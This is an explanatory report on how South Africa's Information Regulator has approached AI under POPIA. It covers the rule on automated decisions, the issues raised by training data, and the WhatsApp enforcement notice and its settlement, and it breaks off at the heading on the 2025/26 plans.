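# The Information Regulator of South Africa on AI and generative AI, 2023 to 2026

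## What the Information Regulator is and how its law reaches AI

The Information Regulator is South Africa's independent authority for data protection and access to information. It dates from 1 December 2016 and enforces two statutes. The Protection of Personal Information Act 4 of 2013 (POPIA) governs how public and private bodies handle information about people, and the Promotion of Access to Information Act 2 of 2000 (PAIA) gives people a right of access to records. South Africa has no statute on artificial intelligence, so POPIA is the main law that applies when a developer gathers South Africans' posts to train a chatbot or a bank uses a model to reject loan applicants. *The regulation of artificial intelligence through data protection laws* (Davis and Trott, 2024) describes data protection statutes as the most common default form of AI regulation in Africa.

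This report uses two terms from POPIA. The responsible party, called a controller in European law, is the body that decides why and how to process personal information. The data subject is the person the information is about, and under POPIA this can also be a company.

### The members and those who speak for them

The Regulator has a chairperson and four other members. A multiparty committee of the National Assembly nominates them, the Assembly approves the nominees by a majority of all its members, and the President appoints them for up to five years. They are then eligible for another term. Section 41 of the South African Government's *Protection of Personal Information Act, 2013* (2013) sets out these rules, and section 39 makes the Regulator independent and accountable to the Assembly.

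Advocate Pansy Tlakula was the first chairperson, according to the South African Government's *President Jacob Zuma appoints Chairperson and members of the Information Regulator*. President Cyril Ramaphosa gave her a second term, from 1 December 2021 to 30 November 2026. Three colleagues have also spoken on AI: Alison Tilley, an attorney and part-time member; advocate Tshepo Boikanyo, the executive for POPIA; and Mukelani Dimba, the executive for education and communication. Boikanyo and Dimba are staff and have no vote. The Regulator decides by majority resolution at meetings with a quorum of three. When the terms of Tlakula and two other members ended on 30 November 2026, only two members were left in office, too few for a quorum.

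Tilley's membership has a gap. She joined in December 2020 (Information Regulator, *President Appoints Members of the Regulator for a New Term*, 2021), but her name is missing from the letterhead of a media invitation sent on 26 February 2026 (Information Regulator, 2026). Parliament's justice committee recommended her for a new five-year term in June (Parliament of South Africa, 2026), and by December *New InfoReg leadership as Tlakula's term ends* (Mzekandaba, 2026) listed her as a current member again.

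### Binding acts, guidance and remarks

Much of what the Regulator has put out on AI consists of speeches and interviews. Section 40 lists making public statements among its statutory functions, along with monitoring developments in computer technology and examining government policy that may affect personal information. None of this creates a duty for anyone. For example, *InfoReg unpacks regulatory complexities posed by AI* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that Tlakula told a journalist on the sidelines of an event that new technology raises questions about compliance and privacy by default. That remark did not require any company to change anything.

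The Information Regulator's guidance notes carry more weight because they show how it interprets POPIA, and so how it may treat a complaint. It has published notes on subjects including direct marketing, information officers and prior authorisation. But no section of the Act makes them binding, and ignoring one is not an offence.

Enforcement notices bind the body that receives them. Codes of conduct are also binding. The Regulator can issue them for a sector or a type of activity after public comment, and a breach of a code counts as a breach of POPIA itself. Section 57 requires responsible parties to get the Regulator's authorisation before certain kinds of processing, including credit reporting. The Regulator may extend that list by regulation to other processing that carries a particular risk for data subjects, and this power could matter a good deal for AI.

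### From complaint to fine

Any person may submit a written complaint, whether or not the information is their own. The Regulator can also, on its own initiative, open an investigation or assess whether processing complies with the Act. It made such an assessment of the pharmacy chain Dis-Chem, as Tilley recounted in BusinessLIVE in October 2023. An attacker had broken into the systems of Grapevine, a company that worked for Dis-Chem, by repeatedly guessing passwords. Dis-Chem told the Regulator but not the people affected. The Regulator found that Dis-Chem had breached the Act and issued an enforcement notice against it, even though the intrusion had happened at a supplier. A business that gives its customers' information to an AI vendor is in a comparable position.

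During an investigation the Regulator can summon witnesses, demand records and, with a warrant, search premises. It can also serve an information notice, which compels a responsible party to report on its processing. This would be the obvious way to find out what an AI developer's training data contains. The Regulator may then refer the case to its Enforcement Committee. The committee consists of at least one member of the Regulator and outside appointees, and is chaired by a judge, magistrate or experienced lawyer. After considering the committee's recommendation, the Regulator may serve an enforcement notice that orders the responsible party to take specified steps or to stop the processing. The recipient has 30 days to appeal to the High Court, which may re-examine the facts as well as the law. An appeal normally suspends the notice, unless the Regulator has declared the matter urgent.

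The fine of up to R10 million comes later in this sequence than press summaries tend to suggest. Section 109 allows it only for an alleged offence. Disobeying an enforcement notice is an offence, but breaching POPIA's ordinary conditions is not, with a narrow exception for bank account numbers. A body that breaches those conditions and fixes the problem within the time allowed therefore pays no fine. *POPIA grace period limits regulator’s fines* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that Tlakula called this grace period "the weakness in POPIA" in September 2026. She was talking about public bodies, but the Act gives private companies the same grace period.

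A body that receives an infringement notice has 30 days to pay, arrange instalments or choose a criminal trial. The maximum sentence at trial for defying an enforcement notice is ten years' imprisonment. If the body does nothing, the Regulator can file the amount with a court as a civil debt. The record of fines so far is modest. Mzekandaba lists two fines of R5 million, on the justice and basic education departments, and notes that the large fines have not materialised because public bodies have challenged them in court. The Electoral Commission and Lancet Laboratories paid R100,000 each. A court halved Blouberg municipality's unpaid R500,000 fine because it was a first offence.

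Even the maximum fine of R10 million would be small for a large AI company. In *The regulation of automated decision making and profiling*, Alkalay compares it with fines under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which can reach 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. An order to stop processing could cost such a company far more than R10 million. Data subjects can also sue for damages, or ask the Regulator to sue on their behalf, without proving intent or negligence.

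### The conditions that AI engages

POPIA sets eight conditions for lawful processing and defines processing to include collection, collation, use and merging. Davis and Trott conclude that building a training set from personal information and applying a model to it both count as processing.

The difficulties begin with collection, for which a responsible party needs one of the grounds in section 11, such as consent, a contract or its own legitimate interests. A developer that copies text from the open web has not asked for consent and will usually have to rely on legitimate interests, to which a data subject may object on reasonable grounds. Section 12 also requires collection directly from the person, with exceptions. One exception is for information that has "deliberately been made public by the data subject", a phrase that also appears in the rules on further use and on sensitive information.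 The phrase covers a post that someone published under their own name, but does not obviously cover what a friend, a newspaper or a leaked database made public about them. Web-scale training sets contain plenty of both kinds of information.

Section 13 requires personal information to be collected for a specific, explicitly defined purpose, and section 10 requires the information to be adequate, relevant and not excessive for that purpose. If the stated purpose is to build a model that can do almost anything, the section 10 rule, known as minimality, gives little basis for judging what is excessive. Davis and Trott see the same tension in systems that learn new tasks over time.

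Section 15 limits further processing to uses compatible with the original purpose. Before training a model on records it collected to treat patients, a clinic would have to consider factors such as how closely the training relates to treatment and how it might affect the patients. The limits are looser for research, provided that nobody publishes the results in identifiable form. Section 14 forbids keeping records longer than necessary and requires their destruction in a way that prevents reconstruction "in an intelligible form". Language models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, so deleting the source files may not be enough. The Act leaves open whether a trained model is itself a record of the information in it.

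The openness condition, in section 18, requires a responsible party to take reasonable steps to tell people what information it is collecting, why and from what source. A developer could argue that notifying millions of strangers is not reasonably practicable, which is a listed exception. Sections 26 and 34 are harder to avoid because they prohibit processing special personal information (health, sex life, race, religion, political persuasion, trade union membership, biometrics and criminal behaviour) and children's information unless a specific exception or an authorisation from the Regulator applies. A legitimate business interest is not among the general exceptions for either category.

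Once a model is in use, the information quality condition in section 16 requires responsible parties to take reasonably practicable steps to keep personal information complete, accurate and not misleading. Section 24 lets people request correction or deletion. A chatbot that invents a criminal record for a real person clearly raises a problem under both sections. Section 19 requires safeguards against loss and unlawful access, and section 22 requires responsible parties to notify the Regulator and those affected of a security compromise.

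POPIA's application to AI is uncertain in two areas. First, the Act does not apply to information de-identified so thoroughly that nobody can re-identify it, but AI makes re-identification easier. Second, Davis and Trott consider it unclear whether inferences, such as a guess at a shopper's gender from past purchases, count as personal information. The definition is open-ended, though, and covers anything "relating to an identifiable, living, natural person", so a guess attached to a named customer seems to fall within it.

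### When a company abroad is covered

Most developers of large AI models have their headquarters outside South Africa. Section 3 of POPIA covers a responsible party domiciled in the country, as well as one domiciled elsewhere that "makes use of automated or non-automated means in the Republic" for more than merely forwarding information. Automated means are equipment that can process information automatically on instruction. For domiciled bodies, the wording also covers processing abroad, so a Johannesburg bank remains covered when its data is on a server in Dublin. Alkalay reads the section more narrowly, as confining POPIA to processing inside South Africa's borders.

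Whether POPIA covers a foreign developer depends largely on where its equipment is. A company that runs its model in a Cape Town data centre uses means in the Republic, but one that copies South African websites and trains its model entirely from abroad may not. The Regulator could argue that it does, because its crawler draws on South African web servers or its app runs on South African phones, but section 3 does not settle either point. The GDPR has a broader test, which Leipsig explains in *Regulating Automated Decision-Making*. It also covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. A chatbot marketed to South Africans from California would easily meet a similar test, but POPIA has none.

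POPIA reaches local customers more easily. A South African insurer or government department that uses a foreign model to process personal information for its own purposes is a responsible party, wherever the model runs. If the vendor only processes the information on the customer's behalf, the vendor is an operator, and a written contract must bind it to POPIA's security measures. Sending the information abroad also requires a basis under section 72, such as consent or adequate legal protection at the destination.

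### Section 71: automated decisions

Only one provision of POPIA deals expressly with decisions made by machines. Under section 71(1) a data subject may not be subject to a decision that meets four requirements:

- It has legal consequences for the data subject or affects them to a substantial degree.
- It rests solely on automated processing.
- The processing is of personal information.
- The processing is intended to provide a profile of the person, for example of their performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability, location, health, personal preferences or conduct.

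Section 71 matters when somebody uses a model to sort, score or reject people. Disputes over training data fall under the general conditions, because training a chatbot on someone's posts is not a decision about that person.

There are two exceptions. The first covers decisions taken in connection with concluding or executing a contract, if the responsible party has either met the data subject's request or taken appropriate measures to protect their legitimate interests. Section 71(3) requires those measures to give the data subject an opportunity to make representations and enough information about the "underlying logic" of the processing to do so. The second exception covers decisions governed by a law or code of conduct that specifies appropriate measures, which the Act does not define for this exception. Leipsig found in 2024 that section 71 refers to the provisions on codes, which refer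 back to section 71, and that no approved code seemed to supply a definition.

Suppose a lender's scoring model rejects a loan application and no employee reviews it. Section 71's prohibition applies because the refusal affects the applicant substantially, rests on the model alone, and uses her personal information to profile her creditworthiness, which the section names. Because the lender refused her request, it can rely on the contract exception only if it lets her make representations and explains the scoring well enough for her to contest it. If the model had approved the loan on the terms she asked for, the lender would not have to do either.

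The applicant may never learn that a model made the decision. Davis and Trott point out that POPIA contains no express duty to notify people of an automated decision. Leipsig makes the same point and adds that the notice required by section 18 covers only the collection stage. Section 71(3) can fairly be read to imply a duty to notify, because people can't use an opportunity to make representations if they don't know about it, and a lender can hardly explain its scoring without revealing that it scored the applicant. But the applicant would still have to find out enough to raise that argument.

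Suppose a clerk sees the model's recommendation and approves it every time. If the clerk's approval counts as human judgment, the decision is no longer based solely on automated processing. Section 71 then doesn't apply, and the person affected loses her right under it to an explanation and to be heard. Davis and Trott discuss a nearly identical case, in which a human confirms a decision after the machine has made it, and say it is unclear whether the section applies. They also noted in 2024 that the Regulator had issued no guidelines on the section.

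Section 71 probably still applies if the clerk never departs from the score, because the section concerns the basis of the decision and such a clerk adds nothing to it. Section 3(3) also requires an interpretation that gives effect to the Act's purpose of protecting privacy, and letting a lender avoid section 71 through a clerk's routine click would defeat that purpose. A lender would argue that "solely" is a strict word and that the clerk had the authority to disagree. The outcome would then depend on evidence of how often clerks overrule the model, what information they see besides the score, and how long they spend on each file.

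### The European ancestry of the wording

Section 71 derives from Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive. Alkalay describes POPIA as based to a significant extent on that Directive, and Leipsig writes that POPIA's drafters meant it to conform to the Directive. Article 15 gave people the right not to be subject to a decision with legal or significant effects if it was based solely on automated processing intended to evaluate personal aspects such as performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability and conduct. Section 71 lists the same four aspects and adds location, health and personal preferences. Tilley quoted the Directive's sentence in her BusinessLIVE column but attributed it to the GDPR, which replaced the Directive in 2018.

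Article 22 of the GDPR keeps the core of the old rule but is broader because it does not require a profile. It applies to solely automated decisions "including profiling". Alkalay gives the example of a camera system that measures a driver's average speed and issues a fine without building a profile. Section 71 does not cover a decision of that type, however serious its effects.

The European exception for contracts is also narrower, because the automated decision must be necessary for the contract, whereas under section 71 it need only be connected with it. Article 22 also allows automated decisions with the person's explicit consent, an exception that section 71 lacks. When a European company relies on contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the outcome, while POPIA gives them only a chance to make representations, possibly to the same system. The GDPR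 also requires companies to tell people that such decision-making exists. However, it protects only natural persons, while POPIA also protects companies, so a small company refused credit by a model can invoke section 71.

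## 2023: first responses to ChatGPT, Grok and AI training data

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In April 2023, Tlakula answered a journalist's question about how the Regulator would deal with it. Tilley followed with an article in October, and Tlakula with an essay in December. All three appeared in the press and had no legal force. None mentions any contact between the Regulator and OpenAI or another AI developer.

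### April: understanding ChatGPT before regulating it

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority temporarily restricted ChatGPT. It objected that OpenAI had no age checks and no legal basis for collecting people's data online to train its models, as Tilley later explained in BusinessLIVE. A few days after the restriction, Tlakula spoke to the technology news site ITWeb following a media briefing at the Regulator's offices in Tshwane. NGO Pulse's *InfoReg examines regulation of ChatGPT, AI in SA* (2023) reproduces the interview. This copy is dated 11 April and places the briefing on 10 April, but Malinga (2023), in *InfoReg resolves 70% of POPIA complaints*, dates it to 5 April.

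Tlakula said her office had been discussing ChatGPT and AI internally and needed to understand the technology before it issued guidelines or drew up a framework. She expected that "data privacy will be mainly violated through these emerging technologies" and doubted whether regulation could cope with the risks. She declined to give a timetable because the office was focusing on problems that already affected South Africans, including direct marketing and surveillance technologies. It was also working with the National Credit Regulator on the illegal sale of personal information.

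The caseload she cited helps explain those priorities. The Regulator received 895 POPIA complaints in the 2022/23 financial year and resolved 616 of them, mostly through settlement or conciliation. It had received 544 the year before. In its statement for the briefing, the Information Regulator (2023) put the increase at 30 per cent, but its own figures give about 65 per cent. The cases it presented that day concerned police officers, music royalties and hospital records. The statement does not mention AI, which came up only in the conversation with ITWeb afterwards.

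Tlakula did not say whether she thought ChatGPT complied with POPIA. The Regulator did not need new rules to examine that question, since the Act was already in force and Italy had acted under general data protection law. An information notice to OpenAI could have given her office some of the technical knowledge she said it lacked, although OpenAI might have replied that POPIA did not apply to it under section 3. Jon Tullett, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told ITWeb that POPIA already covered the information users typed into chatbots. He considered leaks of those prompts the greatest concern.

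In July, the law firm Bowmans suggested that guidelines could include internal AI policies, limits on what employees may upload, and a duty to tell people when a business has uploaded identifiable information about them (Polity, *POPIA considerations in the age of ChatGPT*, 2023). These rules would bind South African businesses that use ChatGPT, which are far easier for the Regulator to regulate than OpenAI. Bowmans also warned that people would struggle to have their information deleted from ChatGPT because OpenAI holds it in the United States. Progress was slow, and in April 2025 *Information Regulator readies for AI era* (Malinga, 2025) still described the Regulator as starting to prepare the way for local firms to use AI ethically.

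### October: section 71 as a sign of the approach

In an article of 6 October 2023, Tilley wrote that South Africa had no AI law, but that POPIA's rule on automated decisions gave "an indication of the approach that might be taken". She paraphrased that rule, section 71, and its exceptions, but left out the right under section 71(3) to an explanation and to be heard, which is probably the most useful part for someone rejected by an automated decision.

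Section 71 is also a poor match for the Italian case that opens Tilley's article. Italy had objected to the collection of data for training and to the lack of age checks, neither of which is a decision about an individual. POPIA's rules on collection and on the grounds for processing are closer to Italy's objection about training data, but Tilley did not discuss them.

She wrote that section 71 closely follows the GDPR, but the "Article 15(1)" she quoted in support is from the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive. The mistake makes POPIA look closer to current European law than it is. Even the Directive was more generous than POPIA in one respect, because Article 12 let people ask for the logic behind an automated decision whether or not the company relied on an exception.

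Tilley asked, "Are the provisions of Popia sufficient for now?" She did not answer directly, but said developments abroad indicated that AI regulation "must at least be considered". She noted that the Regulator is responsible for reporting to Parliament on whether new legislation is desirable. It could therefore formally ask for AI rules, but she did not say whether it intended to. Much of the rest of the article concerned data breaches, which she thought were probably attracting the most attention of all the Regulator's work.

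TechCentral, another technology news site, published an interview with Tlakula on the same day. The site's written summary lists the fine on the justice department, the Dis-Chem case, a reported attack on the State Security Agency and the rise in attacks on public bodies. The list does not include AI, but it ends with "much more besides".

### December: leaked training data and Grok

Tlakula's essay appeared in TechCentral on 11 December 2023, the day after the 75th anniversary of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The headline was about AI giving her sleepless nights. She argued that technology was changing faster than regulators and legislators could learn about it, and faster than people could find out how much privacy they were giving up to use it. She said she was not arguing against technology itself.

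Developers train large language models on many kinds of data, some of which contains personal information. Tlakula argued that collecting and storing this information creates a risk that somebody will leak or break into the training database. She connected this risk to the 1,262 security compromises that organisations had reported to her office since 2021.

Tlakula's figure of 1,262 is hard to reconcile with others. In October TechCentral had reported more than 1,000 incidents in 2023 and about 600 in 2022, which together exceed her figure. The counts may cover different periods, since Tlakula gave no closing date for hers. ITWeb later reported more than 1,700 for a single financial year. All the figures suggest a serious general security problem, but none shows how many incidents involved AI, and Tlakula gave no example of a leaked training database.

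Her other example was Grok, a chatbot she attributed to X, formerly Twitter. Its developer was xAI, a separate company also run by Elon Musk. xAI's *Privacy Policy* (2023) says users may have certain rights, such as access, deletion and objection, "depending on where you are based". Tlakula concluded that people in some regions would have rights and others would not, and that people in the 20 African countries she counted as having no applicable law would be "at the mercy of Grok".

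The policy largely supports her. For users in Britain and the European Economic Area, it lists the legal grounds on which xAI processes their information and where they can complain, and it has a separate section for Americans. It has nothing specific to South Africa or any other African country. xAI did promise to consider all requests, so a user in a country without a data protection law could still ask for deletion, but would have no local statute to compel it.

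South Africans may be less protected than Tlakula's division suggests. They have a data protection law, POPIA, but it may not apply to xAI, which describes itself in the policy as based in the United States. xAI also says in the policy that it trains its models only on the usage data that users choose to provide, such as prompts, uploaded files and feedback. It does not explain what happens to people who never used Grok but whose words reached a model from elsewhere on the internet.

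### A South African's posts in a training set

Suppose a nurse in Durban posts publicly on a social network, under her own name, about her diabetes, her trade union and a named colleague's depression. A developer in California uses servers in Johannesburg to copy the posts and train a language model on them, so POPIA applies.

The posts are personal information even though anyone can read them, because POPIA's definition includes a person's opinions. The colleague is also a data subject because some of the posts are about him. *Publicly available information and your privacy* (2026), by the South African law firm Werksmans, uses the example of a recruiter who scrapes professional profiles. The recruiter still needs a lawful basis, and so does the AI developer. The law is different in California, the developer's home state, where the privacy statute excludes publicly available information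 from its definition of personal information, according to Juta's *What is it about personal information which is ‘publicly available’* (2024).

If the developer relied on its legitimate interests, it would have to show that the processing was necessary for them. If the nurse validly objected, the developer would have to stop processing her information. The Act does not specify what stopping would involve once training is complete. In 2026, Boikanyo discussed retention in models.

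POPIA relaxes three rules for information that the data subject has deliberately made public:

- Under section 12, the developer does not have to collect the information directly from her.
- Under section 15, further processing of the information is not incompatible with the purpose for which somebody first collected it.
- Under section 27, the ban on processing information about health or trade union membership does not apply.

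Werksmans is stricter than the Act on further use. It says the recruiter must keep any further use compatible with the original purpose, even where people deliberately published their details. Section 15(3)(b) of the Act treats further use of such details as compatible.

Under the test in the Juta guide, written by the consultancy Novation, the information must be public, and the data subject must have published it herself and intended to make it public. The responsible party must also be able to prove who published it. The nurse's posts about her own diabetes and her union pass this test, but they would fail if only her approved contacts could see them.

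The post about the nurse's colleague does not fall under the exception for information people make public themselves, because he did not publish it. This matters little under section 12, which has other exceptions, including one for cases where collecting information directly from the person is not reasonably practicable. But depression is health information, so under section 27 the developer would need his consent or another exception, perhaps the one for research, which requires sufficient guarantees that the processing will not harm his privacy disproportionately. This gives the colleague a stronger complaint than the nurse, although he may not have an account on the network. A developer that copies millions of pages would find it hard to separate his information from hers.

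The rules on purpose, minimality and notification protect both of them, and section 18 has no exception for information that people have made public. Both may also ask whether the developer holds their information, but correcting it may be difficult in practice. xAI warns in its privacy addendum for Europe that it may be unable to correct false personal information in a model's output because its models are technically complex.

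Developers can also obtain posts without scraping them. By July 2024, X had a default setting that let it use people's posts and their exchanges with Grok for training, according to MacRumors' *X Training Grok AI On Tweets Without Notifying Users* (2024). Users could opt out on the website but not in the app. Fortune (2024) reported that from 15 November X's policy would also let outside companies train their own models on data they received from X, unless users opted out. Section 15's exception could cover public posts used in this way but would not cover private exchanges with Grok.

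In her essay, Tlakula mentions collecting such posts only as something that increases the risk of a breach. She does not discuss whether it is lawful, although she says that those who process personal information "cannot do as they please with it". Perfect security would remove the risk she describes, but the colleague could still complain that the Californian developer had no right to use information about his depression. A leak of the nurse's own public posts might add little harm because anyone could already read them, unless she had since deleted some.

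Regulators elsewhere have treated the collection of training data as a problem in its own right. Italy's did so in March 2023, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, has since drafted guidelines on it for public consultation. *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) describes scraping as large-scale processing that often happens without people's knowledge.

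The South African Regulator had looked beyond security in a case it announced at the April briefing. Police officers had shared the names, addresses and identity numbers of sexual assault victims in Krugersdorp in a WhatsApp message, which later leaked onto social media. The Regulator found that the police had failed to secure the information, had processed it unlawfully and without consent, and had included more of it than the message's purpose required.

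## 2024 and 2025: the WhatsApp case and a larger role in AI

In September 2024 the Regulator announced an enforcement notice against WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service. This is the Regulator's most developed dispute with a company that builds AI models, but the case concerned consent and transparency, not the training of AI. Separately, in 2025, Tilley told an audience that the Regulator's view of AI had changed, and the Regulator used South Africa's year as host of the G20 to argue for data protection in AI.

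### WhatsApp's 2021 privacy policy

WhatsApp revised its privacy policy on 4 January 2021. The Regulator obtained the text from Facebook South Africa (Facebook was Meta's name at the time) and met to discuss it on 13 January. The next day the Information Regulator (2021) said that users in Europe appeared to have different terms from users elsewhere.

Users had until 15 May to accept the new policy. Those who refused would still receive calls and notifications for a short time, but would be unable to read or send messages. On 3 March the Information Regulator (2021) summarised the objections it had sent to Facebook South Africa.

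One of the Regulator's objections was that WhatsApp needed prior authorisation under section 57 to use the phone numbers in users' contact lists for a new purpose and link them with information from other Facebook companies. The Regulator did not see users' consent as the issue, which makes sense because a contact list includes people who have never used WhatsApp and have not agreed to anything. An AI developer that used phone numbers to match records from several companies in a training set would probably need authorisation too.

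The Regulator was mainly concerned that people in the EU would have much better protection than people in South Africa and the rest of Africa. Tlakula said South Africa had deliberately modelled its law on the EU's, and that she did not understand why Facebook treated the two regions differently. This is a weak legal argument, because no section of POPIA requires a company to treat South Africans as well as it treats Europeans. But the difference does show that WhatsApp could offer better terms.

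The Regulator proposed a round-table discussion. It could do little more then, because organisations had until the end of June 2021 to comply with POPIA. In May it threatened legal action, according to TechCentral, and argued that WhatsApp should apply its European policy in South Africa. WhatsApp disagreed, and an investigation of about three years followed.

### The enforcement notice

By the time of the notice, the Regulator had moved from comparing WhatsApp's policies with each other to checking whether the South African policy complied with POPIA. The law firm Michalsons lists seven sections of the Act that the Regulator found WhatsApp had breached. The list does not include section 57, the basis of the 2021 objection about phone numbers.

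The finding on consent has the widest implications. WhatsApp had made acceptance of the policy a condition of using the service. Juta's *Data Privacy Roundup for 2025 Q3* (2025) quotes the Regulator as reasoning that any pressure to agree, or any disadvantage from refusing, invalidates consent, and that WhatsApp's approach therefore "amounted to coercion". Taken literally, this standard would invalidate the consent behind many free online services. It would also invalidate consent if a chatbot company made users agree to training on their conversations, with no way to opt out. The company could try to rely instead on another ground in section 11, such as its legitimate interests.

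The Regulator also objected to WhatsApp sharing users' information with other Meta companies and third parties, which it treated as further processing that did not comply with section 15. WhatsApp had not clearly explained what it collected or why, and had not justified the need for it.

The Regulator found that WhatsApp had failed to prove that it had adequate security safeguards, but did not find that anyone had broken into WhatsApp's systems. In its notice, the Regulator complained that WhatsApp expected to be "taken on its word", according to Joburg ETC's *WhatsApp Ordered to Comply with South Africa's Privacy Law*. Requiring a company to prove its safeguards could be useful against an AI developer, because the developer has the evidence and outsiders can rarely inspect a training set.

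The Regulator ordered WhatsApp to:

- bring its privacy policy into line with POPIA;
- complete a personal information impact assessment, which examines the risks of processing to the people concerned, and submit it to the Regulator;
- document its processing and publish a manual on how to request records under PAIA;
- show that it had proper security measures and that its sharing with Meta and others complied with POPIA;
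- improve its help pages on subjects such as users' rights, data retention and deleting an account.

WhatsApp had 60 days to comply. It has more than 10 million users in South Africa, according to Mawson (2025) in *SA's information watchdog takes on 'Big Tech'*.

Sources date the notice differently because, according to Michalsons, the Regulator issued it in September 2024 and made it public in April 2025. TimesLIVE's *Regulator issues enforcement notices to IEC, WhatsApp for breach of Popia* reported at the time that Tlakula had announced it at a briefing in September 2024. Techpoint Africa's *Techpoint Digest 1079* (2025) gives WhatsApp's deadline as 10 November 2024, 60 days after 11 September. Mawson and Juta's *Data Privacy Roundup for 2026 Q1 Edition 1* (2026) dates the notice to April 2025.

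The Information Regulator's *Enforcement Notices* page lists the WhatsApp notice under 16 April 2025, but the dates on that page seem to show when the Regulator posted each document. The page lists the Dis-Chem notice under February 2024, although the Regulator announced that notice in September 2023.

### The settlement

WhatsApp asked a court to review the notice and set it aside. On 13 November 2025, before any judgment, Tlakula told journalists that the two sides had settled. WhatsApp had agreed to "a number of enhancements" to the information it gives South African users about its practices. She would not give details because the settlement still had to become a court order, and she said the Regulator would approach the court within days.

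TechCentral quotes Tlakula on WhatsApp's legal action but also reports that WhatsApp chose not to challenge the notice in court. Tlakula's account is more reliable because the Regulator was the other party to the case, and The Citizen's *SA data breaches surge 40% as regulator warns of cybersecurity shortfalls* (2025) quotes the same statement from her.

Deborah Lamola, the Regulator's senior manager for POPIA compliance and monitoring, said WhatsApp had conceded that it did not comply with conditions for processing. WhatsApp's spokesman, who did not repeat this concession, said the company was pleased to have settled and that it protected people's personal conversations everywhere, including in South Africa.

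Tlakula's description is much narrower than the notice. It sounds like the order to improve the help pages, and does not mention consent or sharing data with Meta. The confidential terms may cover both, but WhatsApp's users cannot check. MISA's *WhatsApp* (2025), a statement by the Media Institute of Southern Africa, made this criticism a week after the announcement. It warned that platforms might use settlements to limit their risk without changing how they behave.

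It is unclear whether a court made the settlement an order. Launch Base Africa's *Brinkmanship and Secrecy* reports that one did but does not name the court or give a date, though it gives both for a similar settlement between Meta and Nigeria's data protection authority. No copy of a South African order has turned up. The titles in the Information Regulator's *Media Statements* list, which runs to June 2026, do not mention one, but the Regulator may not have thought a procedural step worth announcing. If there is an order, breaking the settlement could be contempt of court rather than only a breach of contract.

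Launch Base Africa is also the only source to connect the case with Meta AI, Meta's AI assistant. It says, without giving a source, that users who decline the new terms will keep WhatsApp but may find some features limited, including Meta AI. Juta's and Michalsons' summaries of the notice do not mention AI, and Meta launched the assistant in 2023, more than two years after the policy in dispute.

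The settlement ended the case before a court could decide whether the Regulator was right about consent or whether POPIA applied to WhatsApp LLC, an American company. The same article therefore goes too far in arguing that the case set a precedent for every platform in South Africa. The notice shows how the Regulator interprets the Act, but the next company to receive a notice could contest every point of that interpretation.

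The Regulator had financial reasons to settle. Its *2025/2026 Annual Performance Plan* (2025) warns that budget constraints could leave it unable to bring or defend court cases effectively, and suggests settling where necessary. Tlakula reports in the *2026/2027 Annual Performance Plan* (2026) that the Regulator's total budget for 2024/25 was R110.8 million, of which R81.5 million was for staff, and that private companies kept recruiting the people it had trained.

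The Regulator also had weaker penalties available against Meta than its Nigerian counterpart, which had fined the company $32.8 million before settling. South Africa's maximum fine is R10 million, which Launch Base Africa converts to about $550,000, and the Regulator could have imposed it only if WhatsApp had disobeyed the notice.

### Meta, Google and X refuse to release election records

WhatsApp had also argued that PAIA did not apply to it because it operated from outside South Africa. The Regulator rejected this argument in the notice. Meta, Google and X were making the same argument in a separate dispute about the May 2024 elections.

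The complainant, which Mawson names as Platform Transparency, had asked the companies for records on how they classified elections, assessed risks to South Africa's electoral integrity, and applied their global policies locally, according to Moonstone's *Regulator battles for data privacy*. All three companies refused. In September 2024 Tlakula said the Regulator had accepted the complaints and was investigating. Google had reportedly agreed to meet the Regulator, but Meta and X had not, according to Techpoint Africa's *South Africa's Information Regulator serves WhatsApp enforcement notice for privacy compliance*.

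Some of the requested records might have covered automated moderation, although the request was not about AI models or training data. Before the elections, Google had promised to use AI and human reviewers to remove YouTube videos that broke its rules. Records of how it applied those rules in South Africa could have shown whether it kept that promise.

Fourteen months later the dispute was still unresolved. At the November 2025 briefing, Tlakula said it was the Regulator's "firm view" that PAIA applied to foreign companies doing business with people in South Africa. She also said the Regulator had asked for a legal opinion on its powers over such companies, which suggests it was less sure of winning in court. Mawson and The Citizen name only Google and Meta in their reports of the briefing and do not explain what happened to the complaint against X.

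The opinion could affect the Regulator's dealings with AI developers, most of which are also based abroad. But a favourable answer on PAIA would not settle whether POPIA applies to them. Tlakula's test, whether a company does business with South Africans, is closer to the GDPR's than to the one in section 3 of POPIA, which depends on where a foreign company's equipment is.

Even if the Regulator is right about PAIA's reach, it would have trouble enforcing an order. Under PAIA it cannot fine a body that defies an enforcement notice. Michalsons' *Information Regulator ramps up enforcement* (2026) explains that the Regulator may have to seek criminal proceedings against the body's information officer. That would be difficult if the officer lived in California. The Regulator's online list of enforcement notices, with entries up to June 2026, has none against Google, Meta or X. But the list is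 incomplete, since it also omits the notices that the Regulator certainly issued against the Electoral Commission and Lancet Laboratories.

### Tilley in April 2025: a view that had "shifted a little"

In April 2025, at about the time the WhatsApp notice was published, Malinga reported on the Regulator's annual stakeholder session. Answering questions from the audience, Tilley said AI and data protection went together "like a horse and carriage", and that the Regulator would be drawn into making sure AI treated people with dignity. She said its view of AI had "shifted a little" because of developments in South Africa and abroad.

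Tilley said authorities were being asked to scrutinise how companies used personal information to produce AI models and decisions. This went further than in 2023, when her article had concentrated on automated decisions and Tlakula's essay had treated training data mainly as something that could leak. Tilley was now presenting the use of personal information to build a model as itself a matter for data protection authorities. She did not announce an investigation, and Malinga's report does not name a developer.

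Tilley also said POPIA had tried to anticipate AI by requiring "a human being in the loop" when companies automate decisions. Section 71 does not require this, because neither of its exceptions expressly calls for a human. A company could have the same system that rejected an applicant consider her representations.

Her description is closer to the GDPR's right to human intervention. Her remark was unprepared and has no legal force, but an applicant who relied on it might expect a human reviewer, which POPIA does not guarantee. If the Regulator believes section 71 should be read the way she described, it could say so in a guidance note.

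Tilley was vague about the Regulator's next steps. "We do have plans and they are in a great deal of detail", she said, before adding that the Regulator could not pivot quickly to new things. She may have meant plans for AI or the Regulator's annual plans. She also said law reform would be "front and centre", but she had just been discussing how to enforce the Regulator's orders, so the gaps she had in mind may have had little to do with AI.

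### AI in the 2025/26 plans

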